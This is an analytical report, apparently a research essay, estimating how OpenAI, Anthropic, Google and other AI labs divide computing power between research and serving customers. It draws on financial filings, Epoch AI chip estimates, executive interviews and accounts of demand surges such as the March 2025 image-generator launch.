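OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, then its main cloud provider, are a better guide to the split than the $19.2 billion for R&D and the $7.5 billion for cost of revenue, which is what a company spends on delivering its product. Most of the payments were probably for compute, whereas R&D includes researchers' pay, and OpenAI awarded its staff $6 billion in stock in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Zitron believes the R&D part of the payments is the cost of training models.

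Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year* and a TechSpot report both interpret cost of revenue as largely the cost of answering users' requests. Cost of revenue may also include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, about 20%, since Sevilla and colleagues note that normal accounting rules would put it there. Subtracting 20% of revenue from cost of revenue leaves $1.9 billion for 2024, close to the $1.8 billion for inference in the investor documents. For 2025 it leaves $4.9 billion, close to the roughly $4.5 billion that The Information reported as the cost of serving paying users.

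This seems to leave no room for free users. Ars Technica puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 900 million, of whom about 50 million pay. The Information reported more than $8 billion for all inference in 2025, so free users cost OpenAI around $4 billion. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI booked this under sales and marketing, because free access is its main way of advertising. Sales and marketing expenses rose from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion, which fits their guess, but only $0.5 billion of the $5.7 billion went to Microsoft. Unless most free users' requests ran on other companies' chips, part of the cost of serving them must have been recorded elsewhere, perhaps in R&D.

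OpenAI's split for 2025 depends on how much of its R&D spending on computing paid for inference. Press reports put its cloud bill that year at $16.3 billion, and it paid Microsoft alone $10.6 billion under R&D. If about $2.4 billion of that R&D money paid for inference, research took half of the bill, a little over $8 billion. If none of it did, research took about 65%, or more if OpenAI also rented research chips elsewhere. A research share between a half and two-thirds seems most likely for 2025, down from about three-quarters the year before.

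In both years R&D alone cost more than OpenAI's entire revenue, so investors must have paid for much of it.

### Anthropic's filing

For 2025, Epoch AI relied on The Information's reports of Anthropic's "optimistic" projections that December. Anthropic projected $4.1 billion in model training costs, $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product) of 40%. Epoch AI counts the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as inference costs. It calls the estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

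Better figures came with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The cover states that the information "is not complete and may be changed". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, while revenue rose from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion. The net loss of $80.7 billion had little to do with compute, since some $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. The operating loss was only $693 million.

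Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives a separate figure for the second quarter, and the first quarter can be found by subtraction. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts third-quarter compute spending at nearly $10 billion. That figure and the ratio of revenue to compute reported by the research firm Sacra together imply third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion.

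| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | nearly $10 billion |
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | about $17 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.50 | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

These lines combine research with serving. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the disclosed $8.9 billion expense went to R&D, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving customers. A third is just under $3 billion, so if all the rest was research, Anthropic spent about $6 billion or more on research compute in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. But the rest may include other uses, such as serving free users or staff who use Claude for office work.

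If Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on serving its models, it had at least $5.46 of revenue for each dollar of that spending. OpenAI had about $1.50 while GPT-5 was its main model. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic depends on businesses. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, supplied 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026. At $5.46 of revenue per dollar, Anthropic could move a dollar of compute from research to serving and replace it with 18% of the revenue it brought in. OpenAI would need two-thirds. Both figures assume that chip prices hold steady and that the extra dollar earns as much as the average one.

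But the 2025 projections imply only $1.67 of revenue per dollar of serving. Higher prices and models that cost less to run could explain some of the increase, but a tripling within months is so large that the two figures probably cover different things. They are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's research share rose.

The quarterly ratios are more consistent with one another but harder to interpret. Between the first and second quarters, revenue grew about 2.5-fold and compute spending 1.7-fold. Anthropic could have achieved this by moving chips from research to customers, charging more for each token or getting more tokens out of each chip. In the third quarter, revenue per dollar of compute fell. Sacra reports that Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term compute, which cost $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic met much of the demand by renting more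 chips, whether or not it also moved some away from research.

Forlini reports that the company has said it wants to keep improving this ratio. It could do so by selling more from the same chips or by cutting research, since research compute adds to costs immediately but earns nothing until a later model is on sale. If managers or shareholders judged the company by this ratio alone, they would have a reason to favour serving customers over research.

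### MiniMax, Z.ai and the cost of the final run

MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Both spent a large share of their compute budgets on research, partly because they sold so little. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $27 million, so it had few customers to serve, and 95% of its compute spending went to research. A high research share is therefore weak evidence that a company has chosen long-term progress over revenue, because the company may just not have many users yet.

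Because both companies publish most of their models, outsiders can also estimate how much of the research compute went to final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the training cost of each company's released models with a year of its research compute. They used models released about three months after the spending, to allow for the delay between training and release.

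| Company | Research compute over the year | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax total is slightly lower than the $142 million listed in the earlier table for only nine months, so the two analyses cannot both be exactly right. Z.ai's figure covers payments to outside providers but not hardware the company owns.

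Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations in each training run and converted it into dollars:

cost = operations / (chip's rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chips, Nvidia H800s, are rated at 989 trillion operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million. The researchers considered utilisation between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3 for most training, so the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million.

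Missing information about one model can also change a company's result. MiniMax disclosed too little about its video model Hailuo 02 for a precise estimate, and Denain and Wu put its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to about 12%. OpenAI's figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives a cost of $130 million, and the high ones give $1.2 billion.

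Companies behind the frontier should, in theory, spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Denain and Wu note that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and the estimates cover too few companies (three), with error margins too wide, to show whether the pattern holds.

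Even so, final training runs took a minority of research compute at all three. When demand for its products surges, a lab can therefore take a good deal of compute from research without touching the large run that will produce its next model. The cuts then fall on experiments whose results nobody outside the lab would have seen.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

The number of chips a lab uses can help check the dollar figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts chips to H100-equivalents using their rated speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, so a chip rated at twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents, regardless of its memory or the speed it reaches in practice.

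Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the electrical power the company disclosed using, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusts the last figure slightly for rounding and definitions, to about 1.95 gigawatts of computing equipment. It then assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after a delay of up to two quarters.

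The mix of chips matters because newer chips do more computing with the same power. An H100 and its share of the server and network draw about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports roughly 690 of them. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's mix averages around 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million across 1,950 megawatts.

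Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. The middle 90% of the results run from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance, for example, that OpenAI's gigawatt figure includes cooling and other building equipment, in which case the computing equipment used less power and the fleet was smaller.

Dividing OpenAI's rate of cloud spending at the end of 2025 by a plausible rental price gives a second estimate, 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the one based on power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, though their error ranges overlap.

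Anthropic had made no such disclosure, so Epoch AI used a leaked OpenAI memo that put its rival's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. It assumed that Amazon's Trainium2 chips took 52% of the power, at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that Nvidia and Google chips took the rest, at 977. The calculation is roughly

1,380 × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million

with a 90% range from 0.84 to 1.72 million. A competitor's estimate could be biased, but the mix of chips matters less than one might fear. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

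By this count, Anthropic had 68% as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025 but spent only 42% as much on compute during the year. One explanation from Epoch AI is that Anthropic's spending grew mostly late in the year. The S-1 supports this. Anthropic spent $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, so if the press figure of $6.8 billion for the whole year is right, about two-thirds of the spending came in the second half. Amazon's and Google's chips may also have been cheaper to rent.

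None of this shows how the chips were used, so estimating the number of research chips requires multiplying the total number of chips by a research share from the financial accounts. The result combines the errors in both figures.

### Inference on other companies' books

Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the two labs have accounted for these sales differently. Anthropic pays for the compute, records all the revenue and then gives the cloud company a share. Until 2026, OpenAI took 20% of Microsoft's revenue from these sales and did not pay for the compute, so that cost did not appear in its accounts.

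Epoch AI estimates that including these Microsoft chips would raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25%. An even split between research and serving in 2025 would then become 40% research and 60% serving. Anthropic's accounts already include the equivalent compute, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total that year. Excluding it would raise Anthropic's research share from 60% to 67%. If OpenAI's original split was even, Anthropic used a larger share of its compute for research, whether this additional compute is counted for both companies or for neither. In both cases, the gap is wider than the published figures suggest.

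An estimate of how much of the world's computing power goes into running a lab's models should include the cloud companies' chips. It makes more sense to leave those chips out when judging whether a lab gives its researchers too little computing power, since the lab may be unable to reassign the chips to research.

### A smaller share of a larger total

A lab can reduce research's share of compute while giving researchers more of it. If total compute grows by a factor *g*, the amount for research falls only when

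new research share < old research share / *g*

OpenAI's cloud bill grew 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. Research made up 74% of the bill in 2024, and research spending would have shrunk in 2025 only if that share had fallen below 31%. If the share fell to 50%, research spending still rose by more than 60%, to about $8 billion, while spending on serving grew about 4.5-fold.

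The increase in computing power was larger, because chips improved. Applying research's share for each year to the year-end fleet gives research about 285,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025, a threefold rise. These figures are rough because the split in December may have differed from the year's average.

Research received a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024, even though the amount grew. With the same share as in 2024, researchers would have had $12 billion of compute in 2025, nearly $4 billion more than an even split gave them. That difference probably overstates what they lost to products, because the total would probably have been smaller without sales to customers and investors' hopes for more sales, which helped pay for the larger fleet.

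Compute spending has kept growing fast into 2026. Epoch AI finds that it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If research previously received half of OpenAI's compute spending, its share would have to fall below about 16% for research spending to fall.

Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, according to Forlini, under contracts that start between 2026 and 2031. It has also built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud providers. A contract for capacity does not oblige the lab to use it for research or for serving, so these sums cannot be used to predict the future split between the two.

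Growth in total compute protects research much less over a few weeks. Fourfold growth in a year, as fast as any in the industry, is about 12% a month if it comes smoothly. At that rate, a lab that starts from an even split and lets research fall below about 45% of compute within a month has taken chips away from researchers. New data centres also add capacity in large steps, and a surge in product demand can arrive between openings.

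### Dollars, operations and months

Two labs that spend the same amount may get quite different amounts of computing power, because prices vary with the kind of chip, the length of the contract and the date. Anthropic's computing bill rose by nearly 80% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but about half of the new bill was for short-term compute. If that compute cost twice as much per chip-hour as the rest, and prices on the older contracts didn't change, the computing power Anthropic rented rose by only about a third.

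Chips also perform more operations per hour on some kinds of work than on others. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, while engineers keep the chips as busy as they can during a final training run. Suppose a final run accounts for 10% of spending on research compute and reaches 30% utilisation, while everything else reaches 15%. The final run then performs about 18% of the operations. Spending is still the better measure of what a lab gave up, because a chip reserved for researchers can't serve customers even when it is idle.

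Nor do any of these accounts separate safety research from other research, so they cannot provide a safety share.

Financial accounts and outside estimates are weak evidence about surges, mainly because they cover long periods. Suppose a lab with an even split moves a fifth of its research compute to serving for one month, then moves it back. Its research share falls from 50% to 49.2% over the year and to 46.7% over the quarter. The yearly change is far smaller than the gap between the competing figures for OpenAI in 2025, a half and two-thirds. An outsider might notice the change in a quarterly account, but only if the lab reported research and serving separately, and even then could mistake it for ordinary growth in sales.

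## What executives and staff say about who decides

Executives at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have publicly described parts of how their companies divide chips between research and products, allocate them among research teams, and reassign them when a project ends. Their descriptions include details missing from financial accounts, such as which team gets the chips when two want the same ones, but hardly any amounts.

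### Three levels at OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described how the company allocates compute in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Matthew Berman. He said Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, decided how to split compute between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among their teams. A small operations group reassigned the chips. When a new project needed more, the group looked for projects that were winding down and gave it their chips.

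The choice between research and products is not clear-cut, because dropping a product can free chips on both sides. OpenAI gave up its video generator, Sora, in 2026. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those. Sora used a different kind of model from the GPT series, so it needed compute for its own research as well as for serving users. OpenAI kept image generation because it runs on the GPT architecture and shares the GPT series' research. OpenAI also continued some of the Sora research for robotics.

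The electrical power behind OpenAI's chips had roughly tripled in each of the previous two years, yet Brockman said the pain of allocating the chips "goes up, not down, over time". He thinks almost any mathematically sound idea gives decent results, so more projects now deserve chips. In September 2026 he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to cut projects, and that cancelling ones such as Sora was painful.

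OpenAI's leaders can also override the split between research and products. At a conference in June 2025, Brockman said the company had "pulled a bunch of compute from research" for the launch of ChatGPT and again for its new image generator that year. He called this "mortgaging the future" and something "we really, really try not to do" (AI Engineer, 2025, transcript), but he thought it worthwhile because it let people try something new while they were excited about it. I see little reason for an executive to invent this admission, so I take it as good evidence that OpenAI has moved chips from research to products. He did not say how many chips it moved or for how long.

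The people who decide how OpenAI divides its computing power have probably changed since 2025. *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* reports that Brockman now controls all four arms of the company, including the coding agent Codex, the enterprise business and consumer products, while Altman focuses on the stock-market listing and general direction. Brockman may now have to weigh claims to computing power that several executives used to argue over.

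### Google's order of priority

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has more competing demands for computing power to weigh than Altman does. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, serve its search engine, YouTube, the self-driving cars of its sister company Waymo, outside customers of Google Cloud, and the researchers at Google DeepMind. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, Pichai said that Google had always had a compute budget, but that computing power for AI was now "acutely constrained". He spends an hour a week on the problem, using figures that show how much computing power each project and team is using.

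Asked how he compares projects as different as YouTube and Waymo, Pichai said he thinks "in some intuitive way" about what each might be worth in five or ten years. For long projects, he sets technical goals, such as how safely Waymo's software drives, and checks whether the team is meeting them. This method has little in common with the economic models, which compare the value of one more chip in each use. He hopes AI will help him with allocation once Google has connected all the data.

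By October, Pichai was describing a fixed order in which Google gives computing power first to DeepMind's research and frontier model development, then plans for its other businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He said this meant "forgoing short-term revenues" at Google Cloud. 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* quotes the same interview at greater length. In it, Pichai said that staying at the frontier is not negotiable and that Cloud is giving up revenue for it at any given moment. He argued that a company at the frontier notices new abilities earlier and can prepare for them, and that a better model helps its developers build the next one.

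DeepMind's researchers could have first call on Google's new computing capacity and still get much less than half of it. In April Pichai said that half of Google's capital spending was going to Google Cloud, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. He said on Cheeky Pint that the total was about $180 billion, which leaves about $90 billion for everything else, including DeepMind. Capital spending is only a rough guide to computing capacity, since it also pays for buildings and equipment that last for many years.

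DeepMind's priority is also limited by Google's commitments to cloud customers, which Pichai told Cheeky Pint are "sacrosanct". Google Cloud had a $514 billion backlog of such commitments by the middle of 2026. Google plans its capacity two to three years ahead, and the chips available now reflect choices Pichai made in 2024. DeepMind's priority must therefore matter most during that planning. If researchers suddenly need more chips this month, Google can take them from other internal projects or from cloud capacity it has not yet promised to anyone.

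### Noam Shazeer's team

Teams inside Google were competing for chips before the present shortage. In 2023, Google merged its two large AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who leads the combined group, later gave scarce computing power as one reason, saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute to have two" (Fortune, 2026). The merger put both groups under one manager, but researchers still had to compete for chips.

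Noam Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. He left Google in 2021 to start a company, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back. Less than two years later, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) reported this in the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*.

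Shazeer was a vice president and one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models (Quartz, 2026). If a person that senior could lose chips, someone above him made the decision, and few researchers at Google can have had a secure allocation. The other project may also have been research, so his loss does not show that research lost chips to products.

The cut may have been one of several reasons he left, but its role is uncertain. The farewell statement that Quartz quotes praises his colleagues at Google and does not mention compute, though people who leave a company on good terms seldom air their complaints. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes a fierce contest for researchers across the industry. It reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, announced two days after him that he was going to Anthropic.

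Shazeer left in June. In August Google gave DeepMind's leaders new roles, and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the company had to "stay focused on the AI frontier". The priority Pichai described in October may be firmer than the one that applied when Shazeer's team lost its chips.

### Renting chips and renting them out

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. When they use a chip for research, they give up what their own products could have earned with it. A cloud company with its own lab could also rent the chip to outside customers. At $6.62 an hour each, the lower of the two rental prices quoted for early December, 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips would bring in about $48 million a month. Managers can look up that figure when researchers ask for chips, but nobody knows what the research will be worth.

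Microsoft has the same conflict as Google but has described a different order of priorities. On its January 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said that Microsoft first covered the growing use of its own Copilot products, then provided for research and development, and gave what remained to customers of its cloud business, Azure. She said that if all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, its growth would have been above 40%. Azure grew 39%. Hood's statement is one of the few that include a number, but "above 40%" is only a lower limit. The chips Microsoft kept from Azure also went to products as well as research.

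SpaceX seems to be giving outside customers priority over its own AI projects. According to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to those two firms, and Elon Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine. Musk has warned that renting out the chips might be more profitable than developing new AI, and has told engineers they can be fired for wasting GPUs. When rents are high, a parent company's rental business can threaten a lab's supply of chips more than the lab's own products do.

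Having a parent company also has advantages. Google can pay for DeepMind's research out of its advertising profits, so the lab doesn't have to persuade investors every year or serve enough customers to cover its own costs. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on sales and outside funding, which gives them a stronger reason to satisfy paying customers when computing power is short.

But Anthropic, which rents its chips, may have a firmer claim to them than DeepMind has to Google's. Parekh reports that roughly $400 billion of the commitments in Anthropic's stock-market filing are tied to Google's TPUs. If Google always honors its customer contracts, it cannot take those chips back when DeepMind wants them, even though Anthropic is one of DeepMind's main rivals. Shazeer's team had no such contract. Anthropic can also divide what it rents between research and serving without asking Google, while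 DeepMind has to fit into a plan that Pichai reviews. However, Anthropic's protection depends on the terms of each contract, and SpaceX will soon be able to end its agreements with Anthropic at short notice.

### Whether research budgets are fixed

People outside the labs disagree about how quickly chips move between research and serving users. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that there is ongoing competition for compute within leading AI companies. He wondered whether they run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT.

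A reader objected in a comment that labs do not shift compute between research and serving "so elastically". The reader said that each research team gets a budget in advance and always queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it. The reader called this well known but gave no evidence for it, or any sign of having worked at a lab. Still, it is a reasonable description of how a large organisation might share a scarce resource, and it fits Pichai's remarks about budgets and forward planning fairly well.

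Researchers would gain a good deal from borrowing serving chips at night. If a lab with 100,000 chips reserves half of them for serving, enough for the busiest hour, and the average load is 70% of the peak, then 15,000 of the serving chips are idle on average. Researchers who could use all of that spare time would have 30% more compute without taking any from customers. Reinforcement learning, data generation and research agents could use some of it, but pretraining could not. Customers in other time zones and customers' jobs that aren't due until morning would also fill some of the quiet hours.

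Both descriptions could be true of the same lab. Managers might guarantee each team a fixed budget and also let researchers use idle serving chips. Heim's suggestion would then apply to the idle chips and the reader's objection to the guaranteed ones. The deciding factor in a surge is whether managers will break the guarantee, and Brockman's account indicates that OpenAI has done so at least twice. He insists that the company tries hard to avoid it, which suggests that these cases are exceptions and is evidence against hour-by-hour trading of guaranteed chips.

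A lab also partly decides how to divide its computing power when it orders hardware. At the 2025 conference, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked Brockman how a data centre could serve both agents that reason for a long time and assistants that must respond at once. Brockman considered buying two kinds of chip, one for heavy computation and one for quick responses. According to AI Engineer's summary, if demand doesn't match the mix, many of the chips may be useless for the work needed. Specialised chips save a lab money when it forecasts demand correctly, but they are harder to move to other work when it doesn't.

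If teams really do use all their chips, I think fixed budgets leave research more exposed to competition with products, because every chip that managers take for customers stops an experiment. If researchers left a fifth of their chips idle, managers could lend out that fifth without stopping any experiments.

A full queue does let managers choose which experiments to stop, starting with the least promising. To speed up progress, a new researcher's experiment therefore only has to be better than the one it replaces, which is presumably among the worst. So the reader is also wrong to claim that new researchers speed up progress only if their ideas are better than the average colleague's.

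Load graphs, which Heim said he would like to see, could settle much of this. If research use rose every night as customer use fell, chips would be moving between products and research by the hour. If research use stayed flat through the day and dropped for several weeks after a popular launch, that would match Brockman's account.

### Why executives stress scarcity

Executives have reasons to emphasise how short of chips they are. Brockman leads OpenAI's data-centre programme, and Goldman (2025) calls him its "builder-in-chief" in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, much of it for infrastructure, and Dario Amodei has mocked its spending as "YOLOing", according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. When Brockman says OpenAI lacks the compute for even its two most important projects, he is also defending that spending.

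Pichai's remarks also serve Google's interests. He said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027, which encourages customers to sign early. He also gave investors a flattering explanation for any sales that Google Cloud misses, at a time when its revenue was already growing by 82% a year. Rental prices for chips rose through most of 2026, and companies were paying them with their own money, which is evidence that the shortage is real. But Google's interest in describing a shortage is a reason to be careful with claims about how severe it is inside a particular lab.

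Pichai, however, told his October interviewer that some constraint is good even for AI researchers, because it pushes them to find more efficient algorithms or use less memory. If he is right, losing a few chips slows progress less than the loss of compute alone would suggest. But he also has a motive to believe this, because he has to turn researchers down every week.

Shazeer wrote his note for his team, so he had less reason to shape it for investors, but a manager explaining a cut to disappointed staff may not present the other project's case fairly. Executives tend to describe the rules they want people to believe in, while staff are more likely to talk about decisions that went against them.

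Both problems also arise in accounts of safety work. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" for Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release. He gave no figure and did not say what he counted as safety work, so his statement could describe 5% of research compute or 30%. Staff gave a less favorable account of Superalignment, an earlier safety team whose requests for chips OpenAI reportedly refused.

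## What happened when demand for a product surged

The best-documented case of a lab taking chips from its researchers to serve customers came when OpenAI launched an image generator in March 2025. In later shortages, OpenAI and Anthropic also limited what customers could use, delayed or closed products, and rented more chips.

### The image generator of March 2025

OpenAI had no chips to spare even before the launch. In February it released GPT-4.5, a very large model, to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Altman wrote that those on the $20 plan had to wait because the company was "out of GPUs". TechPowerUp quotes him as promising to add tens of thousands of chips the following week, with hundreds of thousands more "coming soon".

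The image generator then became a craze, as people used it to redraw their pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Altman, who spoke of "biblical demand", said that a million people had signed up for ChatGPT in one hour, as Morris (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*. Making a picture takes a lot of computing power, so the new users added heavily to the load.

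OpenAI first responded by rationing its image generator. On 27 March, Altman posted that "our GPUs are melting" and that the company would limit use while it made the generator more efficient. Free users had to wait for the feature, and Altman said they would then get three images a day, according to TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’* (2025). Nolan (2025) noted in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* that Altman didn't give the new limit for other users. The limits were not enough, and Altman soon asked users to "please chill on generating images" and said staff had been unable to catch up since the launch, in posts quoted by Outlook Business' *Ghibli Art Frenzy Meets OpenAI Reality*.

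About two months later, Altman told the journalist Emily Chang in Bloomberg's *Inside Stargate with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that OpenAI had done "a lot of unnatural things" to meet the demand, including borrowing compute from research and slowing the release of other features. He said OpenAI did not have "hundreds of thousands of GPUs sitting around", a remark Okemwa quotes in *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things"*. Brockman's remark in June about pulling compute from research matches this account.

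Altman had a motive to dwell on the shortage, because Chang was visiting the Texas site of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project for which Altman was seeking money and partners. But he could have made the case for more chips by citing only the usage limits, which every user had already seen, without adding that his researchers were short of computing power.

Neither man said how many chips OpenAI moved or when the researchers got them back. Both spoke of the loan as something in the past, so it had probably ended by late May, at most about eight weeks after it began. As a rough estimate from Greenblatt's formula, OpenAI's software progress fell about five days behind if it took a fifth of its research compute for all eight weeks, and about 15 days behind if it took half. But the formula treats all experiments as equally useful. The real delay would be shorter if managers stopped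 only the least promising ones, and longer if they interrupted work that the next model depended on.

### The order of priorities after GPT-5

GPT-5's release in August 2025 increased the load on OpenAI's chips. More people wanted to use the company's models, and a growing share of them used reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering and so need more compute per question. Traffic through the API, which lets other companies' software use the models, doubled within 48 hours, according to BrainAI Pro's *Sam Altman on the GPT‑5 rollout, data centers, Chrome and brain interfaces* (2025), a second-hand summary of a dinner Altman held with journalists.

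OpenAI did something unusual in response and published the order in which it would serve people. The Stack reproduces Altman's list, which ran as follows:

1. Paying ChatGPT users would get more total use than they had before GPT-5.
2. API customers would get the capacity OpenAI had already allocated or promised to them, which left room for about 30% more API traffic.
3. Free users would get a better version of ChatGPT.
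4. New API customers would get what remained.

Altman put improvements for free users ahead of new API business, even though API customers pay for every token and free users bring in almost nothing directly. A company that wanted the most revenue from each chip that month would have chosen a different order. Altman seems to have been thinking about how many people would still be using ChatGPT in later years.

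Research is not on the list. Altman may have regarded its share as settled, or he may have left it out because the message was meant for customers. Nothing he published that week shows whether researchers lost chips again.

OpenAI didn't need to take chips from research. Altman said the company would roughly double its fleet over the next five months, which is about 15% growth a month. If a lab started with an even split between research and serving and gave every new chip to serving over that time, it could triple its serving compute. Research's share would fall from a half to a quarter, and researchers would have as many chips as before. Missing out on the growth would be a real loss for a team that expected to run larger experiments, but none of its running jobs would be stopped.

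Some of OpenAI's other choices that month increased the load. The day after GPT-5 launched, Altman promised to double its usage limits for subscribers to the $20 plan, in a post that Willison (2025) copied to his blog. OpenAI also brought back an older model, GPT-4o, after users complained that GPT-5 was colder, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. These choices suggest that OpenAI was not desperate for chips, or that it thought annoying subscribers would do it more harm than the extra load.

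In the same post, Altman mentioned a feature that could make rationing harder to see. GPT-5 came with an automatic switch that decides which model answers a question, and he said OpenAI was adjusting when it changes models so that people would get the right one more often. A lab with such a switch can also save compute by sending more questions to a model that uses less, and users would notice only that the answers had become worse. Altman wrote that the switch broke on launch day and GPT-5 "seemed way dumber".

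### "Code red" and the researchers who left

In December 2025 OpenAI faced the prospect of losing customers. Google had released Gemini 3 in November, and Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5. Google said Gemini had about 650 million monthly users, over 40% more than in July, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025).

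On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. The Associated Press (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company would delay its work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. People who knew of the memo told Bloomberg that he was redirecting "internal resources", which could equally mean chips or engineers' time (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025).

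Altman told teams to pause side projects, including the video generator Sora, for eight weeks, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman pauses OpenAI projects to strengthen ChatGPT* (2025), a short summary of the Journal's reporting. Customers faced no new limits. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared a code red several times before, whenever it wanted a "focusing effort" on one topic.

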